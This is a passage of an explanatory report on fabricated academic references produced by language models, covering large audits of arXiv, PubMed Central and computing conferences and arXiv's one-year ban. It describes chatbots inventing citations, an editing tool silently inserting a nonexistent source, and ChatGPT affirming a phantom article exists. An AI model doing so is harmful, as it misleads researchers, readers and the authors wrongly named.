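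Tay describes a way for academic search tools to avoid this problem. The database gives each stored passage a code, and the model writes only the code where a citation belongs. An ordinary program then checks that the code belongs to a passage the search returned, and replaces it with the full reference. The model never writes an author's name or a page number, so it can't invent one. This works only with a fixed collection of documents, not on the open web.

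A small workshop study reached a very different conclusion about lookups. Kodali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas*, compared a Crossref lookup with two prompts for GPT-4, one ordinary and one that told it to rely on scholarly databases and cross-check every detail. They report that the ordinary prompt got 6 of 13 references right and the stricter one 10 of 12, while the Crossref lookup got none of 18 right. But they took the correct answers from Crossref, so a Crossref lookup should have matched nearly all of them. The scoring probably counted formatting differences, such as how authors' names appear, as errors. With so few references, the difference between the two prompts could also easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer a careful prompt to a lookup.

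### False references that a search can find

Searching the web can also make a false reference look real. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes one that names him as the author. He edits an academic journal, and in December 2025 he came across a submission that cited "Education governance and datafication", an article he had supposedly published in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. He works on both subjects and has published in that journal, but he never wrote the article. On Google, he found the same title in another journal, dated 2022, with his real collaborator Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. They hadn't written that one either.

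By the time Tay investigated, Google Scholar showed 43 citations to the article. Google Scholar extracts the references from the papers it indexes and tries to match each one to a document. When it finds no match, it sometimes creates a record from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION" and usually with no link to a text. This is useful for real works it can't access, such as books that exist only in print. But a false reference can produce a record too, which then collects citations like any other.

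Some of the papers citing the phantom article are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay suggests that people may have made the first mistakes, for instance by copying references carelessly or merging two real papers. He also notes that the citing papers come from very poor sources, so their dates may be wrong. Williamson found versions of the phantom article dated 2021 and 2022, which a paper from 2019 could not normally cite. So the dates are only weak evidence that the phantom article is older than ChatGPT.

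The same false reference can also appear repeatedly without anyone copying it. According to Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models*, a paper on this case argues that models combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Several authors could therefore have independently received the same title from a chatbot.

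The phantom article misled a chatbot that could search. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the article. It replied that the article existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. A paid version that reasons for longer sometimes found a social media post exposing the fake, but its conclusion changed with the wording of the request.

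Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so a chatbot usually can't read its citation records. Tay thinks the details end up in library catalogues and other sites that chatbots can read. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two databases that many academic search tools use, don't appear to create records for references they can't match. But they can mistakenly count a false reference as a citation of a real paper with a similar title.

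### Real papers that don't support the claim

A correct record confirms that a paper exists, but someone still has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim. The two sides in the Anthropic case disagreed about this even after Dukanovic had identified the real article. It recommends a relative margin of error between 10% and 50% for rare events, and she called this entirely consistent with the 25% in the data scientist's statement. (For an event that happens 1% of the time, a relative margin of 25% means an estimate between 0.75% and 1.25%.)

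Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) objected that a recommended range of 10% to 50% doesn't support Anthropic's description of 25% as "widely accepted". The publishers have a point, because the recommendation allows 25% but doesn't single it out as a standard.

### Checking one reference

Asking the model again is a poor substitute for looking, since it may repeat the same false details. A person can check a single reference in four steps:

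1. Resolve the identifier, by entering the DOI on the DOI system's website. If there isn't one, search for the exact title in Crossref or on the publisher's site. A working DOI isn't enough, because it may lead to a different paper.
2. Compare the title and the full list of authors with the publisher's record. Anthropic's lawyers had the right article open and would have caught the mistake at this step.
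3. Open the paper and find the passage that supports the claim.
4. If the only traces are a bare citation record or other papers' reference lists, treat them as no evidence that the work exists. Look instead at the journal's own contents page for that issue. Some real papers have no DOI, including many well-known AI conference papers, so a missing DOI doesn't prove that a reference is false.

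## Fabricated references in published papers

Authors who skip these checks can publish references that a chatbot invented. To estimate how often this happens, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three are preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the team sampled 10% of the recent ones.

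They estimate that papers added to these collections in 2025 contained 146,932 references that language models had made up. They reached this figure statistically, not by listing each false reference.

### Subtracting the references that never matched

Zhao and colleagues narrowed the references down in four steps:

1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of them.
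2. GPT-4o mini removed entries that probably weren't academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers corrected titles that the software had extracted badly and searched again, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if a record clearly matched or if several papers cited a work with that title.

Many of the references that still had no match are real. Some works aren't in any of these databases, and some titles remained garbled. But that was also true before ChatGPT, and the unmatched share stayed fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers therefore treat the earlier share as a baseline and attribute the increase to language models:

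estimated share made up by models = share unmatched now − share unmatched before 2023

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 0.5% of references had no match before 2023 and 0.9% have none now. Then 90 of every 10,000 references now have no match. About 50 of those are ordinary matching failures, and the other 40 are the excess. The table shows the actual excess for August 2025, the last month in the data.

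| Collection | Excess share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers appear to have scaled up from their sample.

They call the estimate conservative, mainly because they checked only titles, so a corrupted reference with the right title and invented co-authors counts as a match. The Google Scholar step is also lenient, since a false reference passes once several papers have cited it. The phantom article credited to Williamson, which has 43 citations, would probably have counted as real.

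The estimate could also be too high, because anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 would add to the excess. Zhao and colleagues found a larger excess in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of those signs. This makes language models the most likely main cause, though something else may also have contributed.

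### What the estimate can't show about one reference

In the example with 90 unmatched references, nothing distinguishes the 40 excess references from the other 50. We can say only that there is about a 44% chance (40/90) that a model invented any given one. The audit therefore can't show that a particular reference is fabricated, let alone that the person who cited it used a chatbot.

Zhao and colleagues could still study these references as a group. They gave each unmatched reference a probability p that a model had made it up and a probability q = 1 − p that it was an ordinary failure. For matched references, both are zero. They then fitted

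y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is a trait of the reference, such as how much its named author has published. α is a constant, γ and δ account for differences between fields and over time, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β estimates how made-up references differ from real ones in that trait, even though nobody has labelled any reference as made up.

Names in made-up references on arXiv were 22.2% less likely to match a real author's profile than names in comparable real references. When they did match, the author had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in the real ones. The named authors were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be men. This is roughly what we would expect from a program that starts a reference with a likely name, because prominent researchers' names appear most often in the training text.

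The real references in the same papers also skewed towards prominent authors, so chatbots may be shifting credit towards them through correct references too. The evidence for this is weaker, because papers with made-up references tend to come from less experienced researchers, who may cite famous work more often even without a chatbot. The study compared papers of the same date, field and number of references, but on arXiv, last authors on papers with made-up references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers.

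Most of the affected papers contain only a few such references. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

### The audit that began with an embarrassing reference

Maxim Topaz, the Columbia University researcher who led the test of 26 models, also led an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. The audit began with one of his own manuscripts, according to *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026). Topaz routinely used AI tools to polish grammar and formatting. A few weeks after he submitted a paper, the journal asked about one of its references, and he found that the tool had silently inserted a source that didn't exist. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove. He had apparently used the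 tool only for editing, so he had no reason to ask it to flag uncertain references.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a check of 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million PubMed Central articles published between January 2023 and February 2026. A program looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the reference. It filtered the mismatches, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for those that were left. A reference found in none of these counted as fabricated, while one found in any of them counted as a real work with the wrong identifier.

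The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. It estimated the program's precision at 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references the program labels fabricated may be real. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers affected, and CIDRAP gives the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

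| Period | Papers with at least one | Same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

News reports often mention a twelvefold rise, which compares the last column's figure for all of 2023 with its figure for the last quarter of 2025. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about sixfold from 2023 to 2025.

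One paper on urinary surgery had 18 fabricated references among the 30 checked. Each fit the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Some fabricated references may come from paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers that contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects.

The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. They had corrected, retracted or otherwise dealt with the other 45 or so.

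### Why the two audits disagree

Both audits covered PubMed Central, but their rates differ widely. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers and checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% for August 2025, about 20 times as high.

Most of the gap probably exists because the teams could check different references. As Practical Neurology notes, Topaz's team excluded references without a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. An invented article has no such number, so it could enter the audit only if a person or program had attached a real article's number to it. The audit therefore probably left out most fabricated references. The team also didn't measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that its program finds.

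Zhao and colleagues searched for titles whether or not the reference had an identifier, so they caught many more fabricated references. But their figure depends on the baseline, whereas Topaz's team looked for each suspect reference in four databases. The Lancet figure is better treated as a minimum, and Zhao's as a rougher estimate of the total.

In all the audits, the steepest rise began in mid-2024. Topaz's team points out that articles take months to publish, so those written with chatbots in 2023 would appear later. This delay can't be the whole explanation, because preprints appear within days and their rates rose at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer AI tools that search for and insert references by themselves may be responsible.

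### Computing conferences

*GhostCite* compares fabricated references in model output with those in published papers. In its benchmark, 13 models wrote 331,809 usable computer science references, and about half did not match any real title closely enough to count as real. The share without a match averaged 29% for language processing and 80% for digital libraries. It also rose with the publication year the models gave, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Few papers from 2025 could have been in the models' training text.

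Far fewer false references end up in published papers. The researchers collected 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025, and their software flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in those papers. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking the flagged references by hand. More than half were real papers, and another fifth were websites or other non-academic sources. That left 136 corrupted references and 603 that nobody could trace, in a total of 604 papers.

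Some of the untraceable references predate ChatGPT. One 2022 paper cited an article that does not appear in the proceedings of the 2021 conference it was attributed to. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one untraceable or corrupted reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The increase amounts to about 105 of the 14,607 papers from 2025.

The most frequently repeated error was a wrong title for AugMix, a well-known 2020 paper, which appeared in sixteen papers. The researchers traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website that hosts AugMix, so the error may not have involved a language model.

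GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported more than 100 hallucinated references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The company benefits from publicity about the problem, and Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) note in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* that GPTZero's reference checker wasn't publicly available when they wrote. But the finding is plausible, since 53 papers is about 1% of the 5,287 that *GhostCite* collected from that conference.

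Bienz and colleagues checked the references in papers from four high-performance computing conferences. They found no references to non-existent titles in the 2021 papers, but 13 of the 353 papers from 2025 contained a total of 38. One of the invented titles did appear on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a paper. Someone had posted an unfinished text with empty figures under that title on the day the conference's submissions were due.

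### Who checks references?

*GhostCite* also reports a survey of researchers, with 94 usable responses. About 42% admitted copying reference data without checking it. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited papers they hadn't read that a tool had suggested. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a false one. The sample is small, and people who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have exaggerated their diligence, since about 87% reported verifying references.

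Existing checks let most false references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who screen papers but don't review them. Zhao's team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

Requiring authors to disclose their use of AI doesn't seem to help much either. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied had such a rule, and none of the papers disclosed using AI for references. One paper cited a link ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds, but its authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar.

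### The cost to other people

A chatbot can write a false reference in seconds, but a librarian may have to search a journal's back issues to show that the article doesn't exist. Automated checks reduce this work but don't eliminate it. Tay, a university librarian, ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checker, which flagged seven as especially suspicious. He examined all seven by hand and found that each was a real work with a fault in its record, such as a missing DOI or a changed title.

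People named in fabricated references have to disown papers they never wrote, as Williamson did, or figure out which of their real papers someone meant, as Cabanac did. The false credit may raise their citation counts, but it links their names to claims they never made. Fabricated references can also mislead readers. Some of those that Topaz's team found had already spread to other articles, including systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments.

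Tay cites a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references. Anyone who had relied on the book then had to reconsider their own work.

### arXiv's one-year ban

On May 14, 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who don't check what a language model writes for them. In a series of posts on X, Dietterich (2026) set out these terms:

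- **Evidence:** the submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check a model's output. His examples are hallucinated references and leftover remarks from a chatbot, such as an offer to make changes.
- **Penalty:** a one-year ban from arXiv.
- **Afterwards:** a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" must accept any later paper before its author can post it on arXiv.

Everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, however they produced it. TechSpot describes the penalty as a one-strike rule, but moderators must verify the evidence first, and authors can appeal before a ban becomes final. Tay points out that the announcement was on X, not on a formal arXiv page, though Dietterich also explained the policy to *Nature*.

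In September, arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions, twice as many as two years earlier. In October, it limited each author to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv still received 42,000 new papers in the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit also doesn't stop an author from submitting a single paper with a false reference.

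Conferences and publishers have mostly relied on warnings and disclosure. *GhostCite* notes that the organisers of ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, warned authors about fabricated references, and that the engineering publisher IEEE requires authors to disclose AI use. Bienz and colleagues suggest that conferences reject papers containing fabricated references without reviewing them. Topaz's team wants publishers to check every reference automatically before peer review, and to screen papers they have already published.

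### Should one false reference lead to a ban?

Dietterich argues that if authors clearly didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". A false reference is unusually good evidence that they didn't, because confirming that a paper exists is one of the easiest checks an author can make. Someone who didn't look up a title may not have checked the calculations either. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist in Berlin, makes a practical case for the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). She says science has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them, and she expects the ban to mainly affect paper mills.

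Topaz's experience is a good reason not to apply the rule to a single reference. He let one false reference through, but we can infer little from that about the rest of his paper. About 91% of the affected papers in his audit likewise had only one or two fabricated references. A single untraceable reference may not come from a chatbot, because authors can copy one in good faith from Google Scholar, and some real works, such as internal reports, can't be found online.

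Enforcement would also be a huge job. If each affected arXiv paper had two made-up references, the estimate for August 2025 would mean about 1,700 affected papers that month. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that ruling on every case and appeal would be onerous, but that punishing only a few would do little to deter the rest. Selective enforcement could be unfair, too. When a critic predicted that arXiv would go easier on well-connected authors, Dietterich agreed that its process could be biased and invited researchers to study it. The rule about later papers is hardest on newcomers, who have fewer published papers and less experience getting through peer review.

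A rule that holds every listed author responsible would also need a way to confirm that each one had agreed to be listed. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked what would happen if someone put his name on an AI-written paper without telling him.

The case for a ban is much stronger when a paper has several invented references, or one alongside leftover chatbot text, because an innocent explanation is less likely. Dietterich's posts refer to hallucinated references in the plural but don't set a minimum number. For a single reference, arXiv could hold the paper and ask its authors for a copy of the cited work. This would catch a false reference before anyone else could cite it, and an author with a real but obscure source could send it.
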